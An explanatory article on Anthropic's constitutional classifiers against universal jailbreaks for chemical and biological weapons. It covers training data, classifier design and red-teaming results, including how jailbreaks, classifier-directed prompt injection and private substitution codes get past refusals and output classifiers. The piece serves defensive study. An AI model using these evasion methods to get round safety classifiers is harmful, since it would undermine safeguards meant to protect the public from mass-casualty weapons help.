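# Anthropic's constitutional classifiers against universal jailbreaks, 2024 to 2025

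## Universal jailbreaks and the need for a separate guard

Constitutional classifiers are language models that check what users send to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and what Claude answers, and that block a narrow class of content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic built them in 2024 and 2025. The name comes from the "constitution" behind their training, a plain-language list of the categories of content they should block and the categories they should allow. (Anthropic uses the same word for the document that sets out Claude's values, which is a different thing.)

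Constitutional classifiers target the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that removes a model's refusals across a whole dangerous domain. A guard strict enough to defeat attackers tends to block ordinary users too. For example, blocking every mention of chemistry would stop many of these attacks but make the guard useless. A guard also uses computing power on every conversation, and nearly all conversations are innocent. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype, which Anthropic offered outsiders money to break, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The version that went live with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had to do a similar job while keeping refusals and computing use at levels users would tolerate.

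### Refusals and how attackers get round them

A large language model learns a good deal of science while being trained to predict text. Developers then train it to decline certain requests. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. Until May 2025, this refusal training was part of the baseline safeguards for all its models, as Anthropic explained when it announced stronger protections.

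A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks flood the model with a very long prompt, and others change the style of the text. Anthropic notes in the post accompanying its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that researchers described this kind of attack more than ten years ago, and that the company still knows of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

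Many jailbreaks are of little use because they work on one question and fail on the next, or produce answers too vague to act on. Sharma and colleagues therefore define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and obtains highly detailed, specific answers. They have in mind a person without expert training who wants to carry out a complicated technical process. This person cannot check scientific claims, so they depend on getting accurate answers every time. They also need answers to most of the many separate questions the process raises, with more detail than general knowledge provides for the practical steps. A jailbreak that meets the full definition in effect turns the model into a version without safeguards.

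Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that these are matters of degree. A jailbreak is more useful to an attacker the more questions it works on and the less it degrades the answers. The degradation can be considerable, since prompts contorted enough to get past a guard often make the model's answers worse.

Anthropic worried much less about single leaked facts. The biosecurity specialists it consulted, from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, described weapons development as slow and prone to failure, with bottleneck steps that demand both knowledge and skill. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and its safeguards do not aim to withhold commonly available facts such as a chemical formula. To see why sustained access matters, suppose a process has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and an attack obtains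 a usable answer four times in five, independently at each step. The chance of completing the whole sequence is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar simplified model, which they call illustrative. Real attackers can ask again or fill gaps from books, so 1% understates their chance of success. Anthropic concedes a more serious objection, that somebody might extract a complete plan in a short session and then carry it out alone. The company provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis and says that its protection against them is weaker.

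### A deadline without a date

The work had a deadline because of a public commitment by Anthropic. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version in force while the classifiers were in development, the company promises not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The policy links sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. ASL-3 safeguards apply once a model reaches that threshold, or when Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below it.

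Part of ASL-3 concerns the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. The other part, the Deployment Standard, requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic has to meet seven criteria:

- a map of the likely threats
- several layers of defence
- red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on its own system to find weak points
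- rapid repair of any breach
- monitoring
- rules for trusted users who get reduced safeguards
- coverage of models that run on partners' platforms

The red-teaming criterion is the hardest for a classifier to meet. Testing must show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help.

If a model needs ASL-3 before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic may use stopgaps, such as blocking answers or sending questions in the affected domain to a weaker model. If the stopgaps fall short, it must withdraw the model. So the release of a sufficiently capable Claude depended on a working guard, and how soon Anthropic needed that guard depended on how fast its models improved. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below the threshold but did somewhat better than earlier models on proxy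 tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to put the stronger protections on its next frontier model, even if testing had not yet shown that the model needed them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no numerical threshold for how robust safeguards must be. Anthropic interprets the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them, though it admits the same words could be read as requiring safeguards that never fail. It defends the looser reading partly on the grounds that universal jailbreaks were widely available when it made the commitment, and almost anyone could use them. The company says it was promising to end that situation. This reading is defensible, but Anthropic wrote the rule and interprets it, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on compliance. The published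 measurements are therefore a better guide to the classifiers than the ASL-3 label. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, with version 3.0 taking effect in February 2026 and version 3.4 in July 2026.

### What the guard had to achieve

Sharma and colleagues set themselves three goals: robustness to universal jailbreaks, practical viability and flexibility.

To be practically viable, the guard must add little to the cost of running the model or to the delay before a user sees the first word. It must also preserve streaming, the display of an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If the guard checked only finished answers, users would have to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it. The guard must also rarely block legitimate requests. The researchers use "flexibility" to mean that they can extend the guard to new kinds of harm and new attack techniques as these appear.

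A classifier of the kind Anthropic trained scores each text, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developers choose. Lowering the threshold makes the system more robust to attacks, but it also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that the system blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain an answer graded as harmful.

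In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens 1,000 harmless conversations and 100 jailbreak attempts that would all draw a harmful answer from an unguarded model. With the threshold at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier blocks 5 of the harmless conversations and lets 20 attacks through, for a false-positive rate of 0.5% and an attack success rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might let only 4 attacks through but block 40 harmless conversations, making both rates 4%. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a 4% false-positive rate means 40,000 wrongly blocked conversations daily. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so to reduce both, the developers need a classifier that better separates attacks from harmless conversations.

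Claude refuses some requests without any classifier, so a refusal rate can count either all refusals or only the increase caused by the classifiers. The prototype's 44% rate counts all refusals.

### Why not simply train the model to refuse better

Developers already collect successful attacks from human testers or another language model and fine-tune the model on them, meaning they continue its training on a smaller, targeted set of examples. Sharma and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that the model's refusals did not reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code. They report this finding in one sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence on its own. But they add that models trained this way remain vulnerable to several known universal jailbreaks.

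The researchers also considered other defenses. "Unlearning", which tries to erase hazardous knowledge from a finished model, often leaves some of it behind. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data is hard to adjust later. Letting the model reason for longer can improve robustness, but it takes more time and computing. Other methods read or reshape the model's internal activations, but the researchers thought it unclear whether these methods alone could match classifiers.

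Because the classifier is separate from Claude, Anthropic can retrain it without changing Claude when a new attack appears. An attacker also has to get past both Claude's own refusals and the classifier.

The quickest way to make a classifier is to give an existing language model written instructions on what to flag. Anthropic started with these prompted classifiers and had outside organisations and individuals attack them. It then moved to fine-tuned classifiers, which let the team repair weaknesses systematically. A model specialised for a single task can also cost much less to run.

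### The precursor study

A smaller study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), shows in far more detail why the existing defences were not enough. The researchers asked whether anyone could defend a model against just one kind of request, help with making a bomb. They reasoned that this should be easier than defending against everything at once. Three of them were from Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who later led the constitutional classifiers paper.

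They counted an answer as harmful only if it added accurate technical detail missing from the prompt, went substantially beyond a basic encyclopedia description, and left a schoolchild able to build a lethal device. Human judges, drawn from the authors, graded the answers. An automatic grader would have made the test circular, because anyone could use the same grader as the defence and score perfectly. The attackers knew the prompts of the model and any classifier and could see the output probabilities, but had no access to the weights.

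The researchers first tested seven commercial models with ordinary safety training. A collection of 321 existing jailbreaks failed against all of them except two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. An automated method that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works succeeded against six of the seven, but never in more than about 2% of attempts. The researchers then wrote a prompt by hand that put the request inside a respectable-looking question, and tuned it for each model. It worked on all seven, in 20% to 100% of trials, though these percentages are rough because only ten answers per model were graded.

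The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 3,725 attack examples mixed with harmless data in three different proportions. All three variants then completely resisted the existing jailbreaks and the automated rewriting, but the hand-written prompt still succeeded against them in 10%, 50% and 60% of trials. Sharma and colleagues give no figures for their remark about poor generalisation. These results provide some, though for a different model and a different gap in generalisation.

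The team needed a different measure for classifiers, because a classifier with a low enough threshold blocks everything. They set each classifier's threshold just low enough to catch every successful jailbreak, then measured the share of requests it refused from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. They considered the defence broken if that share exceeded 5%. Prompt injection, in which the attacker gets the guarded model to write text that misleads the classifier, broke all five existing classifiers they tested, pushing each one's refusal rate above 30%. The classifier built on GPT-4o, the most capable base model among the five, refused at most 0.24% of the requests under the other attacks the team ran on it, but 100% under prompt injection.

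Wang and colleagues then built their own prompted classifier, CoT-4o, which reads the question and answer together as one transcript. It first disguises the transcript's formatting so that instructions hidden inside stand out as content. It then has GPT-4o reason through a checklist, and blocks the answer if any item is positive or the reasoning doesn't follow the expected format. In an open challenge, participants made more than 3,000 attempts and found six viable attacks. CoT-4o refused only 0.12% of ordinary requests against four of the five families of attack in the main comparison.

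The remaining and oldest family was the 321 existing jailbreaks. One of them got past CoT-4o every time. Because the classifier answers only yes or no, it had no threshold to lower, and its score on the team's metric became 100%. The older classifiers had caught every jailbreak in that collection. Wang and colleagues had repeatedly revised their prompt in response to attacks they knew about, which probably makes the 0.12% figure look better than it should. They concluded that fine-tuning would likely make the classifier more robust.

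Sharma and colleagues did fine-tune, but they also changed what counts as failure. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that no attack could break even once, which is reasonable when a single good answer is enough to do the harm. Sharma and colleagues asked only that no single strategy work across nearly a whole domain, so a system could pass their test and still give some harmful answers. Their January 2025 paper was more optimistic than the December 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues partly because of this easier target and partly because the classifiers were better.

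The table lists the systems that Anthropic tested or deployed up to May 2025. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* introduced their successor in 2026.

| System | Date | Base model of the classifiers | Domain covered | Model guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Tested 2024, reported January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
| Chemical-weapons version | Reported January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
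| Public challenge | 3–10 February 2025 | No name in Anthropic's post | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Production version | Deployed 22 May 2025 | A smaller model than in the public challenge | Biological weapons at first | Claude Opus 4 |

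## From written rules to training data

To train a classifier, a developer needs a large set of texts, each labeled as something to block or allow. Anthropic had language models write these texts from the constitution, and later described this as the novel part of its approach. The process resembles Constitutional AI, an earlier technique in which Anthropic used written principles to train Claude, but for the classifiers the principles only sort content into classes. In the post that accompanied their paper, Sharma and colleagues give the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

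### What the rules cover

Sharma and colleagues publish the constitution for their chemical-weapons version in an appendix. Its harmful side is short and covers chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list, but only in conversations about acquiring them, producing them, preparing them for use, or turning them into a weapon and delivering it. Another rule covers ways of getting around the controls on who can obtain such chemicals, and it extends to the treaty's second list. Naming a chemical is therefore not enough to break the rules, and the harmless side permits "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons.

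The harmless side is several times longer than the harmful side and has three groups. The first covers harmless chemistry in about forty entries, including common medications, the chemistry of baking, soap, batteries and high-school laboratory procedures. A classifier learns from these entries to distinguish the chemistry that pupils, cooks and engineers ask about from the restricted activities. Without them, it could do well in training by blocking all chemistry.

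The group called harmful non-chemistry contains phishing, counterfeiting money, hacking into a power grid and other crimes. These are labeled harmless only in the sense that this classifier should not flag them. Claude's own refusal training has to deal with them. Sharma and colleagues did not want the classifiers to catch someone planning a bank robbery, for example. Training on this group teaches the classifier to distinguish chemical weapons from other wrongdoing, so that it doesn't flag a crime novelist's questions about forged passports.

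The harmless non-chemistry category covers the remaining ordinary topics, such as gardening advice, string theory and making a sandwich. It teaches the classifier what most traffic looks like. A few entries use words from the harmful rules in innocent senses: scaling up agricultural production, developing release systems for a computer program, and increasing one's concentration at work. Sharma and colleagues do not comment on these entries, which were probably meant to stop the classifier from reacting to the words alone.

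*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, calls this failure the keyword shortcut. It describes an input classifier that the company based on Anthropic's idea and released openly. If every training prompt that mentions a dangerous substance is labeled "harmful", the classifier can score well by spotting the name. It will then block teachers, journalists and lawyers who use the same name. To prevent this, the HaloGuard team wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, keeping the topic and much of the vocabulary and changing only the purpose. The counterpart of arson, for instance, is fire investigation, where people also discuss accelerants and ignition points.

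### From a rule to a labelled example

One entry in the harmless chemistry group covers common reactions taught in school. An invented example shows how such an entry becomes training data.

Anthropic first gives the constitution to a helpful-only model, which is trained to help but not to refuse, because an ordinary Claude model would decline to write much of the harmful material. The helpful-only model writes prompts that span the categories. For the school entry, it might write a pupil's question about why baking soda fizzes in vinegar and how to write the equation.

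The same model then writes answers. A harmless answer to the pupil explains that the acid reacts with the baking soda and gives off carbon dioxide. Sharma and colleagues describe generating both harmful and harmless answers for each prompt. A harmful answer to the pupil's question would have to stray into restricted material. Such an answer is still useful for training because the output classifier in this system receives only the answer, not the question. It has to recognise dangerous text whatever the user asked, and leave a safe answer alone even when the question was dangerous.

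Anthropic then prompts another language model to find and remove accidental refusals, since helpful-only models still refuse now and then. Such a model might answer the pupil with an apology about chemical safety. A refusal in the training set misleads the classifier whichever label it has. If it is labelled harmful, the classifier learns that a polite apology is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues also advise removing off-topic answers.

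Refusals are easy to miss in other languages. The HaloGuard team used language models to translate its examples, and one of them responded with a refusal in Swahili. The team's filter looked for English phrases, so the refusal went into the data under a harmless label. The team then switched to comparing each translation's meaning with 16 standard refusals and discarding close matches.

Anthropic applies data augmentation to the examples that pass the filter, making many altered copies of each one without changing its meaning. It translates the examples, has a language model paraphrase them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and varies the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It also combines these changes. For example, it might translate the pupil's question into French, rephrase it as a blunt one-line demand, or put it inside the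 kind of role-play that attackers use. Every copy keeps the label "harmless" because the user still only wants to know about vinegar.

The prototype's training data included augmented versions of both harmful and harmless examples. This matters because if Anthropic had rewritten only the harmful prompts as role-play, the classifier could have learned to block role-play. The HaloGuard team had this kind of problem when it translated only the harmful half of an early dataset. The resulting classifier treated any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The team fixed this by including every language in both the harmful and harmless examples.

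Ciphers are an exception, because Anthropic trained its input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the coded text contains. A pupil who used a home-made code to ask about vinegar would therefore be breaking a rule, even though the chemistry is harmless.

Augmentation can also change a prompt so much that it is no longer the same question, and its label may then be wrong. For their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues compared the answer to each altered prompt with the answer to the original, and dropped the prompt if the two answers had too little in common. They do not describe the same check for the training data.

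Finally, Anthropic adds pools of benign text to reduce false positives. Contractors supplied this text, and Anthropic did not use its customers' conversations. For the prototype, the benign pool consisted of preference-modelling datasets, which developers normally use to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. Outside text may help because, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, prompts written by a language model tend to be too clean, with tidy grammar and explicit requests, and a classifier can end up learning patterns specific to that model. The HaloGuard team therefore modelled its synthetic prompts on the length and tone of real ones. In Anthropic's set, the pupil's question and its altered copies appear beside ordinary requests unrelated to the constitution, all labelled "harmless".

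Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers worked better with more training data and with more augmentations.

### Why harmless examples help to catch attacks

Sharma and colleagues found that the harmless half of the data, which one would expect to reduce false positives, also improved robustness. They tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. They trained classifiers without the synthetic examples from the harmless constitution but kept the fixed pool of benign text. The full version was over 40% more robust than this reduced version.

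Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, it flags pupils' harmless questions, and the developers have to raise the threshold to stay within those limits. The higher threshold also lets some attacks through.

Suppose the developers allow a classifier to block at most 5 of 1,000 harmless conversations. Of the 1,000, 20 are about chemistry, and the classifier gives them all scores between 0.6 and 0.9 because it has seen few harmless chemistry examples. To stay within the limit, the developers set the threshold at 0.85, which blocks the 5 highest-scoring conversations. Now suppose 40 of 100 attacks are disguised as homework and pass because they score between 0.5 and 0.85. The developers then retrain the classifier with many harmless examples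 of school chemistry, and the harmless chemistry conversations fall below 0.3. If no other harmless conversation scores above 0.5, the developers can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the 40 attacks, even if the attacks' scores haven't changed.

Sharma and colleagues offer much the same explanation, but only as a likely one. Leaving out the harmless constitution also made the training set smaller, and they had found elsewhere that more data improves robustness, so some of the 40% could come from the quantity of data rather than its content. Replacing the missing examples with an equal amount of other benign text would have separated the two effects.

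They also removed the three harmless groups one at a time. Each removal clearly hurt performance, especially for the output classifier. No single group was the most important for both classifiers. The same doubt about quantity applies here, but the result for harmful non-chemistry is still informative. The classifiers got worse without it, even though topics such as phishing and counterfeiting have little to do with chemistry.

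*HaloGuard 1.0* divides false positives into two kinds that need different data. A boundary false positive is a safe prompt close to a forbidden one, such as a question about the law on chemical weapons. A baseline false positive is an ordinary request that the classifier blocks for an irrelevant feature, such as an aggressive tone or odd formatting. The report criticises earlier guards, including Anthropic's, for treating the two as one problem, and describes Anthropic's harmless data as a single bucket. This is not quite fair, because the published chemical-weapons constitution has one group for requests near the boundary and another for everyday requests, and the ablation tested them separately. HaloGuard does use more harmless material, which makes up about 65% of its roughly 1.26 million records and mostly lies close to a specific boundary.

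A list of harmless categories is never complete, but developers can extend it by looking at mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for topics that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the harmless constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives. They expect more categories to bring further improvement.

### Attacks written by a model

Most of the augmented examples are single disguised requests, but a determined attacker may lead a model towards a forbidden answer over many turns. To get multi-turn training examples, Anthropic used automated red teaming, in which a language model generates the attacks. Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and prompted it to write new attacks, using the harmful prompts from the synthetic data as targets. The model first outlined a whole conversation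 in stages and then filled in each stage, which made the attacks long and complex enough to be realistic.

An attack counted as a success if the target system did not refuse and its answer met a definition of harmful content. Other prompted models judged both conditions. Successful attacks went into a pool, from which the attacking model could draw examples for its next attempts.

When Sharma and colleagues first trained the classifiers on all of this data, the classifiers blocked too many harmless prompts and did worse on the automated tests. Many of the "successful" attacks had produced something harmful that didn't answer the original question. The researchers added a stricter check, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the answer to each attack with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. If the answers overlapped too little, they discarded the attack.

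Automated red teaming yields only harmful examples. To balance them, Anthropic had a model write a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about the same dangerous topics. In these, a user might ask whether international law bans chemical weapons or how civilians can protect themselves. Together, these two sets made up less than 2% of the training samples in the systems that used them.

Sharma and colleagues report that this small addition improved the prototype's classifiers, but do not say by how much. They left it out of the chemical-weapons version because, in preliminary experiments, the examples labeled benign were too similar to the harmful categories of the new constitution. A classifier can learn nothing useful from the difference between two nearly identical texts with opposite labels. The benign half of the data caused the problem, but Anthropic also dropped the attacks,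 and so lost a source of long, many-turn attacks.

HaloGuard's approach, in which the best harmless example is the one closest to a harmful one, conflicts with this less than it seems to. The HaloGuard team wants each harmless example to share its harmful twin's topic and vocabulary but not its practical content. A separate check rejects or rewrites any harmless example that drifts into usable instructions, since such an example would teach the classifier that dangerous content is safe. The team also permits a narrower range of content on weapons of mass destruction than on subjects such as fraud. Harmless examples near the boundary are probably valuable as long as somebody checks their labels, which gets harder the closer the examples are to the boundary.

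Anthropic continued to pursue automated red teaming, which its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3 lists among the classifier improvements the company had already started to make.

### How quickly the rules can change

Sharma and colleagues call their method flexible because a new threat requires new rules and another training run, but no new examples labelled by hand. They say they adapted their classifiers quickly, without collecting data manually, whenever they noticed a weakness during development. The same labelled data can also train other kinds of safeguard, such as small detectors that use a model's internal activations. Anyone who wants to know what a classifier is supposed to block can read the list of rules.

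The switch from the prototype to the chemical-weapons version supports this claim only weakly. The team wrote a new constitution and trained new classifiers on it, but the prototype already covered chemical weapons along with the rest of the CBRN domain, so the team was narrowing its subject rather than moving to an unfamiliar one. HaloGuard is a better test of whether the method carries over to other subjects, because outsiders applied the method to 29 harmful areas, from fraud to self-harm. They still had to write a great deal, with rules that fill 46 files and contain 2,940 subcategories. The harmless twins refer to real laws, court cases and institutions, and a check of these references found errors in about 3%. A developer who covers a single domain has far less to write, but the method partly replaces the work of labelling examples with that of writing and checking rules.

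New subjects and new attack techniques also call for different fixes. A new technique usually changes how somebody asks, not the forbidden subject, so a longer list of forbidden subjects would not help much against it. Sharma and colleagues say in their post that Anthropic can rapidly adapt the constitution to cover novel attacks, but for a new technique, the classifier has to be trained on examples of it. Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 describes a way to get them, in which a language model writes many variants of a known attack and the developers retrain a classifier on the variants. According to Anthropic, this substantially reduces the success of similar attacks but helps less against dissimilar ones.

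In its report on the deployment safeguards, Anthropic estimates that it can often fix a weakness within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers. It expects fundamental flaws to take weeks or months, because they may require a new kind of defence. The training pipeline therefore makes common repairs fast, provided that Anthropic has noticed the attack.

Outsiders cannot fully check how the pipeline works. Sharma and colleagues state that they omit certain details to keep the system secure, and they do not say which ones. They print the constitution for the chemical-weapons version but not the one for the prototype that outsiders attacked. This secrecy is reasonable because a full description would help attackers look for gaps, but it means that a team repeating the work has to write its own rules and make its own training set, as Astroware did.

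In the paper, Sharma and colleagues list practical tips for such teams but warn that they did not test all of them in controlled experiments. Published comparisons support two of the tips: specifying the harmless categories carefully, and using more data and more kinds of augmentation. The researchers cite only preliminary experiments for leaving out benign examples too near the boundary and for adding harmless categories after each round of mistakes. They call it crucial to filter refusals out of the synthetic data but report no experiment comparing classifiers trained with and without the filter.

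## How the input and output classifiers decide

Anthropic used its labelled data to train two classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's prompt, along with any earlier turns and the system prompt. The output classifier scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and does not receive the prompt. If either score passes its threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

### Why there are two

Most jailbreaks alter the prompt but still produce a readable answer. An attacker may fill the prompt with hundreds of invented examples, or append a string of characters that a search program has found, but still wants dangerous instructions in plain language. Those instructions look much the same whatever prompt produced them, so Sharma and colleagues rely on the output classifier to stop many of the best-known universal jailbreaks, including both of these.

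One test by Sharma and colleagues supports this. It used attacks whose disguises did not appear in the training data. The input classifiers did worse on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, as usual, though the gap shrank as the classifiers got larger. The output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks. The researchers suggest two reasons. An output classifier reads only answers, so it never sees the new disguise in the prompt. These attacks also tended to make the guarded model's answers worse, and the garbled answers may have looked more suspicious. If the second reason is right, the unfamiliar attacks were an easier test for the output classifiers, which makes their result less impressive.

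The output classifier's weakness is text written in a private code. Suppose caramel recipes were forbidden. An attacker tells Claude to write "sand" for sugar and "rope" for butter, then asks for the recipe. Claude explains how to heat the sand until it turns amber and when to stir in the rope. The output classifier receives only this odd, harmless-looking text, which the attacker can quickly translate back.

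The input classifier receives the code as part of the prompt, and its ban on coded communication also covers any other attempt to make the answer unintelligible to someone who hasn't seen the question. Standard encodings such as Base64, which rewrites text in a small fixed alphabet, are less of a problem because anyone can decode them without the prompt, as Sharma and colleagues pointed out in a 2026 follow-up paper.

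The input classifier also flags openly dangerous requests, so the two overlap. Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. They tested the prototype on a random tenth of the prompts that outside attackers had sent. Claude with ordinary refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

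The 14% is low for an unguarded Claude. Even a helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guard. Sharma and colleagues give no figure for the output classifier alone, so their result shows that adding it helps, but not how much of what the input classifier blocked it could have blocked by itself.

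If the input classifier fails to recognise a private code, the output classifier is unlikely to correct the mistake. Anthropic later replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the question.

### The input classifier completes a sentence

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Anthropic used this next-token prediction for classification. It puts the whole conversation inside a fixed prompt, which describes what to look for and ends with the question of whether anything in the dialogue is harmful. The prompt allows two replies, one stating that the dialogue was harmful and the other that it was not, and supplies the first words, "The dialog was". The next word has to be "harmful" or "not", so the classifier never has to write more than one token, and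 the probability it gives to "harmful" can serve as the score. If that probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the system blocks the prompt.

Sharma and colleagues publish the prompt for the chemical-weapons version, which sets two criteria: whether any turn requests or provides information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons, and whether the user tries to teach the model a cipher, a new language or some other form of encryption, whatever the content. The prompt warns that dangerous material may be buried in a long harmless text or disguised by fiction or obvious substitutions. It instructs the classifier to flag anything completely unintelligible, but not to flag a cake recipe just because it could in principle be code for a weapon, if nothing about it looks suspicious.

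Read literally, the second criterion also applies to a novelist who asks Claude to learn a language she has invented. The output classifier could not reliably judge an answer in that language.

Sharma and colleagues also gave the same prompt to an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as one of the prompted classifiers they compared theirs with.

The input classifier doesn't need Claude's answer, so it can run while Claude starts to process the prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues noted in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, that a classifier much smaller than the model it guards need not delay the first word of the answer. This applies better to the chemical-weapons version, which has smaller classifiers, than to the prototype, whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded.

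### The output classifier gives a score at every token

To preserve streaming, the output classifier gives a fresh score after each token instead of a single verdict at the end.

As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers that also reflects the text before it. The model's last layer normally converts this list into probabilities for the next token. For the output classifier, Anthropic added a much simpler layer called a linear value head. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds the results to get the logit, $z$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05. The classifier stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each new token takes only one more step.

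The output classifier's score estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, including the part Claude has not yet written. If an answer begins in a way that usually leads to dangerous instructions, the score can rise before any appear.

When the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that from the Claude 4 models onwards, programmers using the API can see a streamed answer break off partway with "refusal" as the stated reason. The page also covers classifiers for other subjects, such as hacking. When Claude itself declines a request, the programmer receives an ordinary text answer. After a classifier intervenes, the programmer has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, because attempts to carry on lead to further refusals.

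Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's predictions are. The training process adjusts the classifier's weights to make the loss smaller. Sharma and colleagues use this one:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

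- $t_{1:T}$ is the full answer, a sequence of $T$ tokens.
- $y$ is the label of the full answer, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
- $T'$ is a position in the answer, and $t_{1:T'}$ is the text up to and including that position.
- $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's score at that position, the estimated probability that the full answer is harmful given the text so far.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the binary cross-entropy, the penalty for a wrong score. With $p$ as the score, it equals $-\ln p$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one.
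- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token-prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text of the answer itself.
- $\lambda$ is a fixed number, chosen by the developers, that sets how much the next-token-prediction loss counts.

The second term, which matters most, adds up the penalties at all positions, so the classifier has to do well throughout the answer and not just at the end. The first term is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. It continues to train the classifier on ordinary text prediction, presumably so that it retains the knowledge of language it started with.

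For example, a four-token answer might get scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.30. If the answer is harmful, the four penalties are about 3.91, 3.00, 0.49 and 1.20, which add up to 8.61. Most of that comes from the first two tokens, because their scores put the probability of harm at only 2% and 5%. If the answer is harmless, the penalties are 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 and 0.36, for a total of 1.37, mostly from the third token.

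Each training answer has one label, and nothing marks the sentence where the harmful content begins. The loss applies that label to every position, so it penalises a low score on the opening words of a harmful answer even when those words are harmless. If 1,000 training answers begin with the same polite sentence and half of them go on to become harmful, the classifier has no basis for distinguishing the two halves at the end of that sentence, and a score of 0.5 gives the lowest total penalty. Sharma and colleagues describe this problem in their 2026 paper. A score of 0.5 for a harmless opening is uncomfortably close to any threshold the developers are likely to want.

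### Each token's own score, or the highest so far

The loss does not define the score at a given position. Sharma and colleagues considered two definitions and used a mixture of them.

The simpler option is to use the value head's probability at that token, $\sigma(z(t_{1:T'}))$. Each position then contributes separately to the loss and gets its own correction, which makes training stable. But this does not match how the system uses the scores. In the four-token example, the score rises to 0.61 and then falls to 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops the answer at the third token, before the score falls. Scoring each token separately rewards the classifier for that later drop, even though the user's answer has already been stopped.

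The alternative is the cumulative maximum, the highest probability up to and including the current token. The scores in the example become 0.02, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.61. This matches streaming, where the system cannot take back a decision to stop. It also changes the penalty used in training. If the four-token answer is harmless, the false alarm at the third token counts again at the fourth, raising the total penalty from 1.37 to 1.95. In a harmless answer of 600 tokens, a false alarm at the third token would count at every later position unless a higher score replaced it. If the answer is harmful, the total falls from 8.61 to 7.90, because a drop in the score after the alarm no longer adds to the penalty.

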